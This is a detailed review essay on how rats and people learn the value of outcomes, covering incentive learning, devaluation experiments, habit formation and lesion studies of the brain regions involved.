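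These rats had only one action to perform, so a Pavlovian association between the chamber and the solution could also explain the result. To rule this out, Lopez and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each rat drank one solution while thirsty and a different one while not thirsty. The rats were then made thirsty and learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Twelve of the 36 rats never learned to pull the chain, so the results come from the remaining 24.

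By the end of training, the rats performed the two actions at almost the same rate, 6.0 and 6.2 times a minute. When the rats were tested in extinction while not thirsty, they performed the action that had earned the solution they had previously drunk while not thirsty less often than the other. The chamber had been paired equally with both solutions, so it can't explain the preference.

The order of events also suggests that rats store facts and values separately. A rat first learned what the solution was worth to it when it wasn't thirsty. It didn't learn which action produced the solution until several days later, and in the test it used the two pieces of knowledge together. It could hardly have done this if it stored only a single strength for each action.

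The same thing seems to happen with temperature. In a 1979 experiment that Lopez and colleagues cite, Hendersen and Graham taught rats in a hot room to make a response that kept a heat lamp from warming them further. When the room was cold, the rats went on avoiding the lamp, even though they should have welcomed its heat. They responded less only if they had already felt the lamp's heat in the cold.

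### Tasting a food again after illness

Illness can also change what a food is worth to a rat, and in 1991 Balleine and Dickinson asked whether the rat has to discover this change too. Butterfill outlines their procedure in *Lecture 16*. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose, which was then devalued by illness. In a step added to the usual procedure, some rats tasted the sucrose again before the extinction test. Rats that did not taste it again pressed as if it had never been devalued. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the rats needed "an opportunity to contact the reinforcer [the sucrose] after aversion conditioning".

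Dickinson has described a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no reluctance until he saw the stalls and began to feel nauseous, and the first mouthful made him gag. The illness had already given him an aversion to watermelon, but that aversion did not affect his decision to look for more.

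Ordinary devaluation experiments usually work without a separate second taste, probably because the procedure already includes one. Experimenters typically pair the food with illness on several days, so from the second day on the rat is eating something that has already made it sick. Letting a rat eat its fill has the same effect, because the rat is still eating the food as it becomes less appealing.

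If that is right, pairing a food with illness once should not change how often an animal performs the action that earned it. But when Rescorla tested this in the early 1990s, rats performed the action less often after a single pairing, even though they had no further chance to taste the food.

Balleine and Dickinson replied that a rat that falls ill after eating can learn two different things. It can learn that the food predicts something bad, just as a tone can predict an electric shock, or it can come to find the taste itself disgusting. The rat can take the prediction into account straight away, because it is a fact about what follows the food. But disgust changes how the rat will react to the food, and the rat can't know about that change until it reacts. An injection of lithium chloride can hurt as well as cause nausea, so Rescorla's rats may well have learned both.

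This is a reasonable answer, but it needs an independent way to tell which kind of aversion a rat has. Otherwise, whenever rats stop pressing without tasting the food again, a defender of the value claim can say that they must have learned the food was a warning, and no result could count against the claim. The answer also narrows the value claim, because if the food's new status as a warning can reduce pressing, a rat doesn't always have to consume an outcome again before it stops working for it.

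### How a taste could set a value

Dickinson and Balleine think that a need influences these actions through "learning about one's own reactions to primary incentives" (quoted in *An Interface Problem*). Suppose a thirsty rat drinks sucrose solution. It tastes good, and better than it would if the rat weren't thirsty. The rat stores how good it was, along with the fact that it was thirsty. When the rat is next thirsty and near the lever, it remembers that pressing brings sucrose and recalls how good sucrose was when it was thirsty.

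We can extend the earlier arithmetic to this case. Suppose each action has a 0.8 chance of delivering its outcome, and a rat trained hungry has stored a value of 5 for both sucrose and pellets. When it first becomes thirsty, it has no stored value for either outcome in that state. If it falls back on the old values, both actions come out at 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it has no preference. Suppose it then consumes both while thirsty, and finds that sucrose has a value of 8 and dry pellets a value of 1. The sucrose action now comes out at 6.4 and the pellet action at 0.8, so the rat prefers the sucrose action before it has earned either outcome while thirsty.

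In this account, a need first changes how things taste. Lopez and colleagues cite the physiologist Michel Cabanac, who proposed in 1971 that the pleasantness of a food or drink depends on the body's current state. They also cite Kent Berridge's work on the mouth movements rats make when they taste something, which researchers commonly treat as a sign of how much a rat likes the taste. Food deprivation increased rats' positive movements in response to nutritious solutions, and salt depletion changed their reactions to salty water. Lopez and colleagues' own experiments were about thirst, but they knew of no direct evidence that thirst had such an effect.

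The animal's reaction to the food then sets the food's stored value. Balleine and colleagues tested this in 1995 with ondansetron, a drug that prevents nausea. Rats that took the drug while tasting a food again after illness were later more willing to work for the food, even with no drug left in their system. That makes sense if the rats had stored how the food made them feel at the second taste, and is harder to explain if they only needed a reminder of what the food was.

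The rat must also store which need the value applies to. In a 1968 study, Revusky found that rats drank relatively more of a flavoured solution if they had first tasted it when very thirsty, whether or not they were thirsty when tested. If incentive learning worked that way, rats that first drank their solution when they weren't thirsty should have pressed less for it in every test. In the experiments of Lopez and colleagues, they pressed less only when they weren't thirsty during the test. When they were thirsty, they pressed about as much as rats that had been thirsty when they first drank the solution.

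How widely a rat generalises from one experience is much less clear. In 1996 Shipley and Colwill repeated the shift from hunger to thirst, and their rats at once favoured the action that had earned sucrose, without ever having drunk sucrose while thirsty. They had used a weaker solution than Dickinson and Dawson. Dickinson and Balleine then tried a weaker solution and got the same result. They argued that very dilute sucrose tastes much like water, which every laboratory rat has drunk many times while thirsty, so the rats already knew what it was worth.

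The explanation is plausible, and the effect of concentration supports it. But it fits the rest of the evidence only if rats generalise surprisingly little. Balleine's rats must often have experienced ordinary food losing its appeal as they filled up, yet they didn't apply this to the pellets. Rats seem to generalise from water to weak sugar water but not from one dry food to another, and nobody could have predicted this from the value claim alone.

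### Going to the food tray

In Balleine's 1992 experiments, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a flap to reach each pellet in the food tray. Changing their hunger affected the two actions differently. Rats trained hungry and then tested when full for the first time in the experiment kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained when full and then tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often.

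The rats' behaviour at the flap alone would suggest that hunger immediately changes what they want, but their behaviour at the lever alone would suggest that it doesn't. The same rats behaved in both ways within a single test, so we can't explain the difference by saying that some hadn't noticed the change in their hunger.

Balleine and Dickinson explain going to the tray as mainly a Pavlovian response to a place that signals food. Dickinson and Balleine hold that signals for an outcome can motivate an animal according to how relevant the outcome is to its present need, even if the animal has never had the outcome in that state.

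This route can also affect lever pressing, which makes some apparent counterexamples to the value claim hard to assess. Rats that learned to press a lever for salty water when they were thirsty but not short of salt press more the first time they are short of salt. The new need appears to have raised the value of salt, even though the rats had never tasted it in that state.

In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas trained two groups of rats to press a lever. One group earned salty water by pressing and received plain water whatever they did. The other group earned plain water and received salty water whatever they did. Dickinson and Nicholas then made the rats short of salt and tested them in extinction, when pressing earned nothing. Both groups pressed equally often, although only one had ever earned salt by pressing. The salt shortage increased pressing, and the increase was larger in rats that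 had encountered more salty water in training. So the shortage made rats more active in a place where they had found salt, but didn't make them pursue salt by the action that had produced it.

Extra pressing on a single salt lever therefore doesn't count against the value claim, though a preference for it over a sugar lever would.

### The salt cue

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge's 2013 experiment is the most striking case of a need that changes behaviour without relevant experience. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, call it the "Dead Sea salt" experiment. From time to time, a lever came through the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about as salty as the Dead Sea, or three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came through the opposite wall with a different sound, followed by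 a squirt of sucrose. Nothing followed a third lever. The rats could not avoid the salt water or trigger the sucrose.

The rats approached and nibbled the sucrose lever but turned away from the salt lever when it appeared. Some pressed themselves against the far wall.

On a later day, the experimenters injected the rats with deoxycorticosterone and furosemide, two drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of a severe lack of salt. The rats had never been in this state before. The first few times the salt lever then appeared, without any squirt, they went up to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in this state. They engaged with it more than ten times as much as they had in training, and nearly as much as with the sucrose lever. Some licked their lips at the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes good.

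The rats' behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable. The need for salt also can't have amplified the value they had already stored for the salt lever, because that value was negative. Doubling a value of −4, for example, would give −8, and the rats should then avoid the lever more strongly.

Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever must have reminded the rats of the outcome's saltiness, separately from how unpleasant it had been. The rats' current need then gave saltiness a new value. On this account, the rats kept a fact (this lever means salt) separate from a value (salt is horrible), and could replace the value without consuming anything, and so without incentive learning.

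Robinson and Berridge also looked for a protein that marks recently active neurons. Activity in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to much of the brain's motivational circuitry, rose significantly only when the rats both needed salt and saw the salt lever. In the nucleus accumbens, one of the regions it supplies, the need alone produced at most a third as much activity as the need and the lever together. The need therefore seems to have changed what the lever meant to the rats, not just made them more aroused.

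These findings are consistent with the value claim as Dickinson and Balleine stated it, because that claim concerns actions an animal performs to get something. The salt lever wasn't salty, and nibbling it had never produced anything. But the result rules out the broader claim that a rat's brain can't treat something as good until the rat has found it good in the relevant state. If the brain can work out that salt is now good when a cue for salt appears, it is puzzling that it can't work out that sucrose is now good when the rat is thirsty and facing the lever that used to earn it.

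Dayan and Berridge suggest that a bodily need may act on the brain's valuation circuits more directly than a learned aversion does, since a new aversion has to compete with the animal's older, pleasant memories of the food. This may help explain the illness experiments, but not Dickinson and Dawson's, where the change was also in a bodily need. Dayan and Berridge also propose that long training can blur a rat's expectation into something like "tasty food", which would not be affected by a change in the value of one particular food. But the rats that Lopez and colleagues tested chose between the lever and the chain according to which solution each had earned, so their expectations can't have been that vague.

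### Byrnes's reconciliation

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, has tried to explain both sets of results with a single model. He proposes that the parts of the brain that learn make two kinds of prediction about whatever the animal is perceiving or thinking of doing. The first is a general estimate of how good that thing or action is, which the brain learns from how similar ones have turned out. The second consists of many narrow predictions about the body, such as that the animal is about to taste salt.

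The hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions and have inborn rules for responding to them. One such rule might be that a coming taste of salt is good when the body is short of salt. But these older parts of the brain have very little information about the world, so they can apply the rule only when a prediction of salt reaches them.

Byrnes mainly suggests that the narrow predictions fade quickly with delay and intervening steps, while the general estimate extends much further. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came the instant it withdrew, so seeing the lever produced a prediction of salt strong enough to trigger the inborn rule. A rat that presses a lever for sucrose still has to walk to the tray, open the flap and drink. With those steps in between, on this account, the thought of pressing produces only a weak prediction about drinking.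 That leaves the general estimate, which the rat learned while it was hungry.

This would explain the flap, because opening it is the last thing a rat does before it eats, so the prediction of eating should still be strong at that point. It also fits a 1995 study by Balleine and colleagues, in which rats performed a sequence of two actions for food. A change in hunger directly affected the later action much more than the earlier one. Dayan and Berridge cite this study as evidence that the direct effect is stronger for actions closer to the outcome.

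Byrnes explains the 1983 salt experiment in a similar way. Being in the chamber had coincided with getting salt, so the chamber itself produced a weak prediction of salt. When a rat was short of salt, that prediction made whatever it was thinking of doing seem like a good idea. Pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do, so the rat pressed it, whether or not pressing had been the way to get salt.

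On the usual account, pressing depends on incentive learning because it is an instrumental action, and nibbling the cue doesn't because it is Pavlovian. On Byrnes's account, the difference depends on how close the animal is to the outcome. The existing experiments mostly can't distinguish these accounts, because the Pavlovian responses in them also come closest to the food. Experimenters could test them by training a hungry rat to press a lever that squirts sucrose straight into its mouth, then making the rat thirsty and testing it in extinction. On Byrnes's account, the rat should favour that lever even if it has never drunk sucrose while thirsty, whereas on the usual account it shouldn't. Experimenters could also put a long gap between a cue and the salt it predicts, which should weaken the sudden attraction if Byrnes is right.

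Byrnes acknowledges other explanations. Rats may have an inborn rule for salt that has no equivalent for sugar water, since a lack of salt can kill. The rats in the salt experiment may also have been less inexperienced than they seemed. They had probably been slightly short of salt at some point and had probably eaten slightly salty feed, so they might have generalised from that. In January 2026 Byrnes also conceded that, at least in people, some bodily predictions are triggered more widely than the watermelon story suggests. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt queasy just thinking about it, even with no stall in sight.

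If Byrnes is right, the rats in the lever experiments have an inborn valuation of drinking when thirsty, but they can't use it when deciding whether to press, because the thought of pressing doesn't produce the prediction that the valuation responds to. The value claim would then be true of lever pressing because of the distance between the action and its outcome, not because a rat has to learn everything it values.

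### Where the claim holds

A shift from thirst to hunger doesn't fit the pattern so far, because it affected a goal-directed action at once, while a shift from hunger to thirst had not. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose solution and the other for salty water. When the experimenters made them hungry instead, the rats favoured the action that had earned sucrose, without an extra session of drinking sucrose while hungry. The chamber can't explain this preference, because every rat had earned both drinks in the same one.

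The experimenters attribute this to an asymmetry between thirst and hunger. Rats that are short of water eat less dry food, so a thirsty rat is usually somewhat hungry as well. If so, these rats had been drinking sucrose while partly hungry throughout training, and had unintentionally been taught its value in that state. Hungry rats with plenty of water aren't thirsty in the same way, so rats shifted from hunger to thirst haven't learned what the reward is worth when they are thirsty. This explanation fits what we know about rats, but like the explanation for dilute sucrose, it relies on experience that nobody measured.

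The value claim is therefore best supported for actions such as lever pressing, which come some steps before eating or drinking, when rats move from hunger to thirst or between strong and weak versions of either need. Even there, it holds only for outcomes unlike anything they have already consumed in the new state. It is doubtful for illness, where Rescorla found an effect without a second taste. It is false for approaching a food tray or a cue, since this behaviour changes as soon as the need does. For salt, the evidence shows that a new need can transform a rat's reaction to a cue, but not that it can direct the rat to the particular action that used to earn salt.

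The experiments are also too small to rule out a direct effect. They detected no effect of a new need on inexperienced rats, but a small one could easily go unnoticed among eight animals whose rates of pressing vary a great deal. Lopez and colleagues more cautiously write that needs such as thirst "exercise minimal direct control" over goal-directed actions.

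## What does it show when devaluation fails to change behaviour?

In the incentive learning experiments, rats kept working for an outcome because they had not yet learned what it was worth in their new state. With enough practice, rats will also keep working for an outcome they have already learned to dislike.

In 1982 Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses in training, and others made 500. Adams then paired the pellets with illness and tested the rats in extinction. After 100 rewarded presses, rats that no longer liked the pellets pressed less than control rats that still did. After 500, they pressed about as much as the controls. In 1985 Dickinson used this result to argue that practice gradually turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

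The result is odd if training only gives a rat information. The second group had five times as much evidence that pressing brings pellets, yet its pressing no longer depended on the pellets' value.

### Why some training produces habits sooner

Whether lever pressing becomes a habit depends on more than the number of rewarded presses. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses if the lever works throughout each session. But when the lever worked only during a 30-second tone, rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

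The reward schedule also makes a difference. On a ratio schedule, the number of pellets is proportional to the number of presses. If one press in ten produces a pellet, a rat gets 2 pellets a minute by pressing 20 times a minute and 4 by pressing 40 times. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a delay and the next press collects it. Suppose the delay averages 30 seconds and the rat presses at random moments. At 20 presses a minute, the rat takes another 3 seconds on average to collect each pellet, so it gets one every 33 seconds, or about 1.8 a minute. At 40 presses a minute, it gets one every 31.5 seconds, or about 1.9 a minute, so pressing twice as fast produces only 5 per cent more pellets.

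Rats form habits sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. Dickinson's explanation is that an action stays goal-directed while the animal experiences a correlation between how fast it responds and how often it is fed. This could also explain why overtraining produces habits, since a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and so never learns how pressing more slowly would affect how often it is fed. Bouton points out that few experiments have tested this explanation of overtraining.

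An experiment from Bouton's laboratory counts against a weak correlation between pressing and food as a full explanation of habit. In the original tone procedure, about half the tones ended before the rat had earned anything. The experimenters compared this with a version in which rats earned at least one pellet during every tone, keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same. Only the rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit. Yet both groups pressed and ate during the tones and did little of either between them, so both experienced a strong correlation between pressing and food. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable, and that an action performed without attention is a habit.

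### Does a habit store any value?

On the standard account, a habit is the kind of link Thorndike described, which reward strengthens during training but which keeps no record of the outcome. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that reward does not strengthen habits even during training. In their theory, a habit grows whenever the animal repeats an action in the same situation, whatever follows. We can write a simple rule of this kind for a rat that presses:

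new habit strength = old strength + 0.1 × (1 − old strength)

If the rat does something else in that situation, a 0 replaces the 1 and the habit weakens. Starting from 0, ten presses in a row raise the habit's strength to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, whether a pellet is worth 5 units or 1. Rewarded actions still tend to become habits, because a goal-directed process keeps choosing them, so the animal repeats them.

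The two theories differ about what happens in extinction. If reward strengthens habits, each unrewarded press should weaken the habit, but if repetition strengthens them, each unrewarded press should strengthen it slightly. In that case, the eventual decline in pressing must have another cause, such as a goal-directed process that learns that pressing no longer produces reward.

Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, doubts that the difference is so dramatic, because the strength of a habit helps determine which action is chosen and so works like a value. Habit strength does play that role in choice, but a strength of 0.65 contains no information about how good the pellets were. If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, an outcome's value affects action only through the goal-directed process, and habits preserve the choices that process has made.

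### Attempts to create habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining has the same effect on people as on rats. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, participants pressed less for that snack, but after three days of training, they kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to get such an effect, two of which closely copied Tricomi's procedure.

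| What participants did | Participants | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressed a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Pressed a key to earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
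| Pressed a key to earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, the experimenters devalued one response by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. Participants then cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other. Participants in the other four experiments also responded less for the devalued outcome, and none of the five experiments gave convincing evidence that extra training reduced this effect. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials per signal adjusted reliably less than the group with 4, but the group with 96 did not, which is hard to explain if habits grow with practice. The evidence against a training effect was moderate in the three reward experiments and inconclusive in the two avoidance experiments.

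*Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories and again found similar results after one and three days of training. The stress of lying in a brain scanner might have encouraged habits in Tricomi's participants, but a later study that also used a scanner found no effect of training either.

Pool and colleagues suggested that one day of training might have already formed a strong habit, so two more days could add little. When they sorted participants by how much devaluation had changed their pressing, most people in both groups had hardly changed.

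Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought it more likely that many participants still wanted the snack. In their version, 107 students earned gold bars and diamonds that counted towards a cash payment. The experimenters then told them that one of the two would now lose them money. Training length again made no reliable difference to the average effect of devaluation. This time, though, 71 participants adjusted strongly, including 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. Most of the other 36 also adjusted to some extent. If one day had already produced the strongest possible habits, three days should not have left people more flexible.

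Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two earlier snack studies and found that participants whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, tended to change their pressing less. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so a failed devaluation may not explain everyone who kept pressing, although ratings of liking are a rough measure. The sorting method also had a flaw. In the 2026 data, it classed some people as insensitive although they never pressed for the devalued outcome in the test, because they had pressed so little in training that their pressing could hardly fall further.

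Changing the causal relation between action and reward, instead of the reward's value, has not revealed habits either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, from October 2025, reports three experiments in which pressing at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of training reduced their pressing as much as people with less training.

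Perhaps these experiments were too short, or too unlike daily life. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the training from the laboratory to a phone app, and longer training then made people less sensitive to devaluation.

### Giving people less time to think

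People may form habits in the laboratory but override them whenever they have time. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 experiment in which Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this idea. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four images. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped after about 40 trials, once they knew the pairs. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the images.

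In the test, participants had to respond on the last of four tones, and the image appeared at varying times before that tone. With little time to prepare, the highly practised group pressed the old key more often than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the two groups did equally well. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, a 2025 paper, found a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Extra practice biased them towards the more familiar set when they responded within about a second, but this bias had largely disappeared by about 2.5 seconds.

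These experiments show that practised responses can interfere with new ones, but they don't test sensitivity to value, because no outcome lost its value. Someone could press the old key by mistake while knowing what each outcome was worth.

In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. Two groups of just under 30 people each had 1,440 training trials over six days. One group then had to withhold responses that earned a devalued outcome, and the other had to replace some old responses with new ones. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. Time pressure brought out the old responses in the replacement test but not in the devaluation test.

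This may be because stopping a response is different from choosing another one, rather than because devaluation affects habits differently. In an experiment by David Luque and colleagues, participants had to make a different response once an outcome had been devalued. Even when they responded correctly, they were slower than when the outcome kept its value, and this delay grew with practice only under time pressure. So devaluation can reveal a habit in people, but perhaps by slowing the correct response rather than by causing an incorrect response.

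### Ruling out the other explanations

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, object to the usual practice of calling an action a habit whenever devaluation fails to change it. Failing to find a difference between two groups is weak evidence that none exists, and an animal might also keep pressing the lever because it is confused or forgetful.

A rat that keeps pressing after devaluation may still value the pellets, or it may no longer know what pressing earns. It may also have learned the pellets' new value but failed to retrieve it during the test, or it may be pressing out of habit.

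Experimenters can check how much of the food an animal still eats and, as Bouton's laboratory does, devalue the food in every chamber they will use for testing. They can also ask people how much they want each snack. In the snack experiments of de Wit and colleagues, both training groups ate similar amounts and reported wanting the snack they had eaten less than the other one. But some individuals may still want the eaten snack even if the group average falls, and even people who are full may press to earn a snack for later. Smokers in one experiment kept working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, apparently because they expected to want more later. A consumption test would not detect this motive, but telling people that an outcome now costs them money largely removes it.

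Checking for weak action-outcome knowledge takes a different test. Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016), in *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, trained people to open boxes by pressing the left or right key. A picture on the front of each box indicated which key to press, and another picture inside was the outcome. The experimenters then showed two outcomes together, one crossed out, and asked which key had earned the other. The pictures from the fronts of the boxes were absent, so people could not answer from a habit of responding to them. De Wit and colleagues used questionnaires instead, and everyone in their two avoidance experiments scored 100 per cent. Such a score shows that people can report the knowledge when asked, though perhaps not that they can use it within a second.

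Failure to retrieve the new value is harder to rule out. In the coin experiment, participants saw for ten seconds which coins had lost their value, then had to remember this while responding quickly to a series of signals. If the mistakes disappeared when the experimenter left the list of devalued coins on the screen, forgetting would be a better explanation than habit. An experimenter could also let rats taste the food again shortly before the test, away from the lever, as in the incentive learning experiments.

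When the lever delivers the devalued food again, even highly trained rats quickly press it less, as Balleine and Dezfouli note. This does not show whether their earlier pressing was habitual, because the food may either remind them of its new value or directly weaken a habit.

Even with all these controls, a group that responds more persistently does not necessarily have stronger habits. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for devalued outcomes more than other people do. De Wit and colleagues suggest that people with and without the disorder may form equally strong habits, but that patients are less able to override them. In an earlier study they cite, patients' errors were related to how well they knew which response earned which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which signal. The evidence for habit would be stronger if the effect grew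 with practice and faded when people had longer to respond, as in Hardwick's experiment.

### Changing the context

Experiments from Bouton's laboratory provide evidence that rats keep their knowledge after forming a habit. Rats first had a little lever training in one chamber, then much more in a second chamber with a different look, smell and floor. The experimenters devalued the pellets in both chambers and tested the rats in extinction. Rats that no longer wanted the pellets pressed as much as the controls in the second chamber, but less than the controls in the first. In another experiment, rats with the same kind of training were also sensitive to devaluation in a third chamber, where they had never pressed a lever.

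Since these were extinction tests, the rats must already have known what pressing used to earn and that they no longer liked it, but this knowledge did not affect their pressing in the chamber where they had formed the habit. This is hard to reconcile with a later model by Pérez and Dickinson, in which learning a habit erases the goal-directed knowledge.

A surprise, like a new place, can make a habit sensitive to devaluation. In one experiment, rats that had formed a habit got an unexpected meal of a different kind of pellet in their home cage just before the test. Those that no longer liked the training pellets then pressed less than those that still did. Both groups had eaten the extra meal, so fullness can't explain the difference.

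Bouton thinks participants in the failed human experiments may similarly have formed habits that some feature of the procedure switched off. This is possible, but hard to test until someone identifies that feature and removes it.

### Habits as sequences

Most of these experiments rest on the assumption that habit and goal-directed control compete to produce each response. Balleine and Dezfouli think the two work together. With practice, an animal joins several movements, such as pressing the lever and going to the food tray, into a single unit. A goal-directed process can choose the whole unit, and its movements then follow one another without being evaluated separately. Similarly, when you type a familiar password, you decide to log in but don't decide to press each key.

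In one experiment, rats alternated between two actions, each of which earned its own food, so the first food came just before the second action. The experimenters extinguished both actions and then gave the rats the first food for free. The rats resumed the second action rather than the one that had earned that food, even when the food had been devalued. In related experiments, rats performed an action less vigorously after the food it earned was devalued, though a signal could still prompt them to choose that action. So a food can serve as a cue for what to do next regardless of its value, while the value of the food an action earns affects how vigorously the rat performs it.

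Frölich and colleagues found that learned sequences also influence people's choices. Their 100 participants pressed keys as targets appeared on a screen, often in a repeating sequence of twelve that nobody had told them about. Occasionally two targets appeared at once, one with an 80 per cent chance of reward and the other with a 20 per cent chance. Participants still chose according to the chance of reward, but they were biased towards whichever target came next in the learned sequence. This bias was stronger in people who had learned the sequence better.

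The sequence account explains why devaluation might not affect a press in the middle of a routine. It less easily explains why Adams's rats kept starting new bouts of pressing throughout the test. If a goal-directed process chose each bout for the sake of the pellets, disliking pellets should have stopped the rats from starting. In Balleine and Dezfouli's fuller model, the situation can prompt an action before the rat evaluates its outcome, so a rat might start pressing if that evaluation came too late or was too weak to stop it. Experimenters could test the account by recording the first movement of each sequence separately from the rest. If a goal-directed process chooses whole sequences, rats should start fewer of them after devaluation but usually finish those they start.

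## Are knowledge and value held in different parts of the brain?

The behavioural experiments suggest that knowledge and value can change independently, but the same cells or connections might still carry both. To find out, neuroscientists damage or silence parts of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do.

Ideally, lesion studies would find a double dissociation. Suppose damage to one region stops rats from learning which lever earns pellets, but not from learning what pellets are worth. This is weak evidence that knowledge and value are held separately, because learning about levers may just be harder, and any brain damage might impair the harder task first. If damage to another region has the opposite effect, difficulty can't explain both results, and the two kinds of learning probably depend on at least partly different machinery. Even then, neither region has to be where the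 rat stores what it learns, because the damage might only block information stored elsewhere.

A rat needs both knowledge and value to pass a devaluation test, so a failure doesn't show which kind of learning the damage has impaired. Experimenters can narrow this down by silencing a region during just one stage of the experiment. Silencing it during lever training can interfere with learning about the actions, and silencing it during devaluation can interfere with learning about the food. Silencing it during the extinction test can interfere only with remembering and using what the rat has already learned.

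### Learning what an action earns

*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) collects the main studies of permanent brain damage in rats. The table shows whether the rats still adjusted their actions after devaluation.

| Damaged region | Damage before lever training | Damage after lever training |
|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | Impaired | Normal |
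| Dorsomedial striatum (posterior part) | Impaired | Impaired |
| Basolateral amygdala | Impaired | Impaired |
| Insular cortex (taste region) | Impaired | Impaired |
| Nucleus accumbens, core | Impaired | Impaired |
| Nucleus accumbens, shell | Normal | Normal |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Normal | Normal |
| Hippocampus | Normal | Normal |

Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the rat's brain, disrupts goal-directed choice only if it happens before training. Rats that have already learned which food each lever delivers still avoid the lever for the devalued food after the damage. Rats seem to need this region to acquire action-outcome knowledge, but not to keep or use it.

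The posterior dorsomedial striatum may store that knowledge, because rats still need this region after training. The striatum lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions. But the knowledge could also be stored elsewhere and influence actions through the striatum.

Reinhold, Iadarola and colleagues (2025) show in *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall* that an animal can need part of the striatum to learn something without storing the memory there. They taught mice to reach for a food pellet after a cue. In nine mice, they silenced the tail of the posterior dorsomedial striatum for one second at each cue over 20 days of training. These mice barely improved, while seven control mice learned to time their reaches to the cue. Yet silencing the same area in mice that had already learned made no difference. They never devalued the pellets, so the mice may have learned a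 habit rather than what reaching would achieve.

Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues (2018), in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, tested knowledge and value in the same animals. They used a drug to silence either the neurons running from the prefrontal cortex to the mediodorsal thalamus, a deeper structure, or those running the other way. Each rat had learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. The experimenters devalued one food and tested the rats. Later, they made one action pointless by providing its food whether or not the rats performed it, and tested them again.

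Silencing the neurons from cortex to thalamus made rats ignore the devaluation, but they still avoided the pointless action. Silencing the neurons from thalamus to cortex stopped rats from avoiding the pointless action in the extinction test, and also seemed to weaken their response to devaluation. This second effect fell just short of statistical significance, with seven rats in each group. If this effect is real, silencing can remove sensitivity to value while sparing sensitivity to the causal relation, but not the reverse, which is only half of a double dissociation. The rats also received the drug before both training and testing, so the impairments could reflect a failure to learn or a failure to use what they had learned.

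Some evidence suggests that the human prefrontal cortex represents an outcome before it arrives. Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, scanned 59 people and found activity patterns in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that distinguished the outcomes people were about to earn. Stronger patterns were associated with larger adjustments in behaviour after outcomes were devalued. Stein and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and a correlation can't establish that people used these patterns to choose.

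### Learning and remembering what an outcome is worth

The basolateral amygdala, a group of cells deep in the brain, is the best-studied candidate for learning value. Rats with damage there still press levers and approach food much as usual, according to *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making*. But they have trouble choosing according to what a particular food is now worth.

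In *Incentive memory*, Parkes and Balleine (2013) investigated when rats need the amygdala and when they need the insular cortex, the part of the cortex that handles taste. They used the two-action version of devaluation, with a filling meal of one of the foods. Before either the meal or the test, they infused one of the regions with ifenprodil, which blocks a receptor that neurons use in learning. The drug abolished the effect of devaluation when infused into the insula at either time, but when infused into the amygdala, it did so only if given before the meal.

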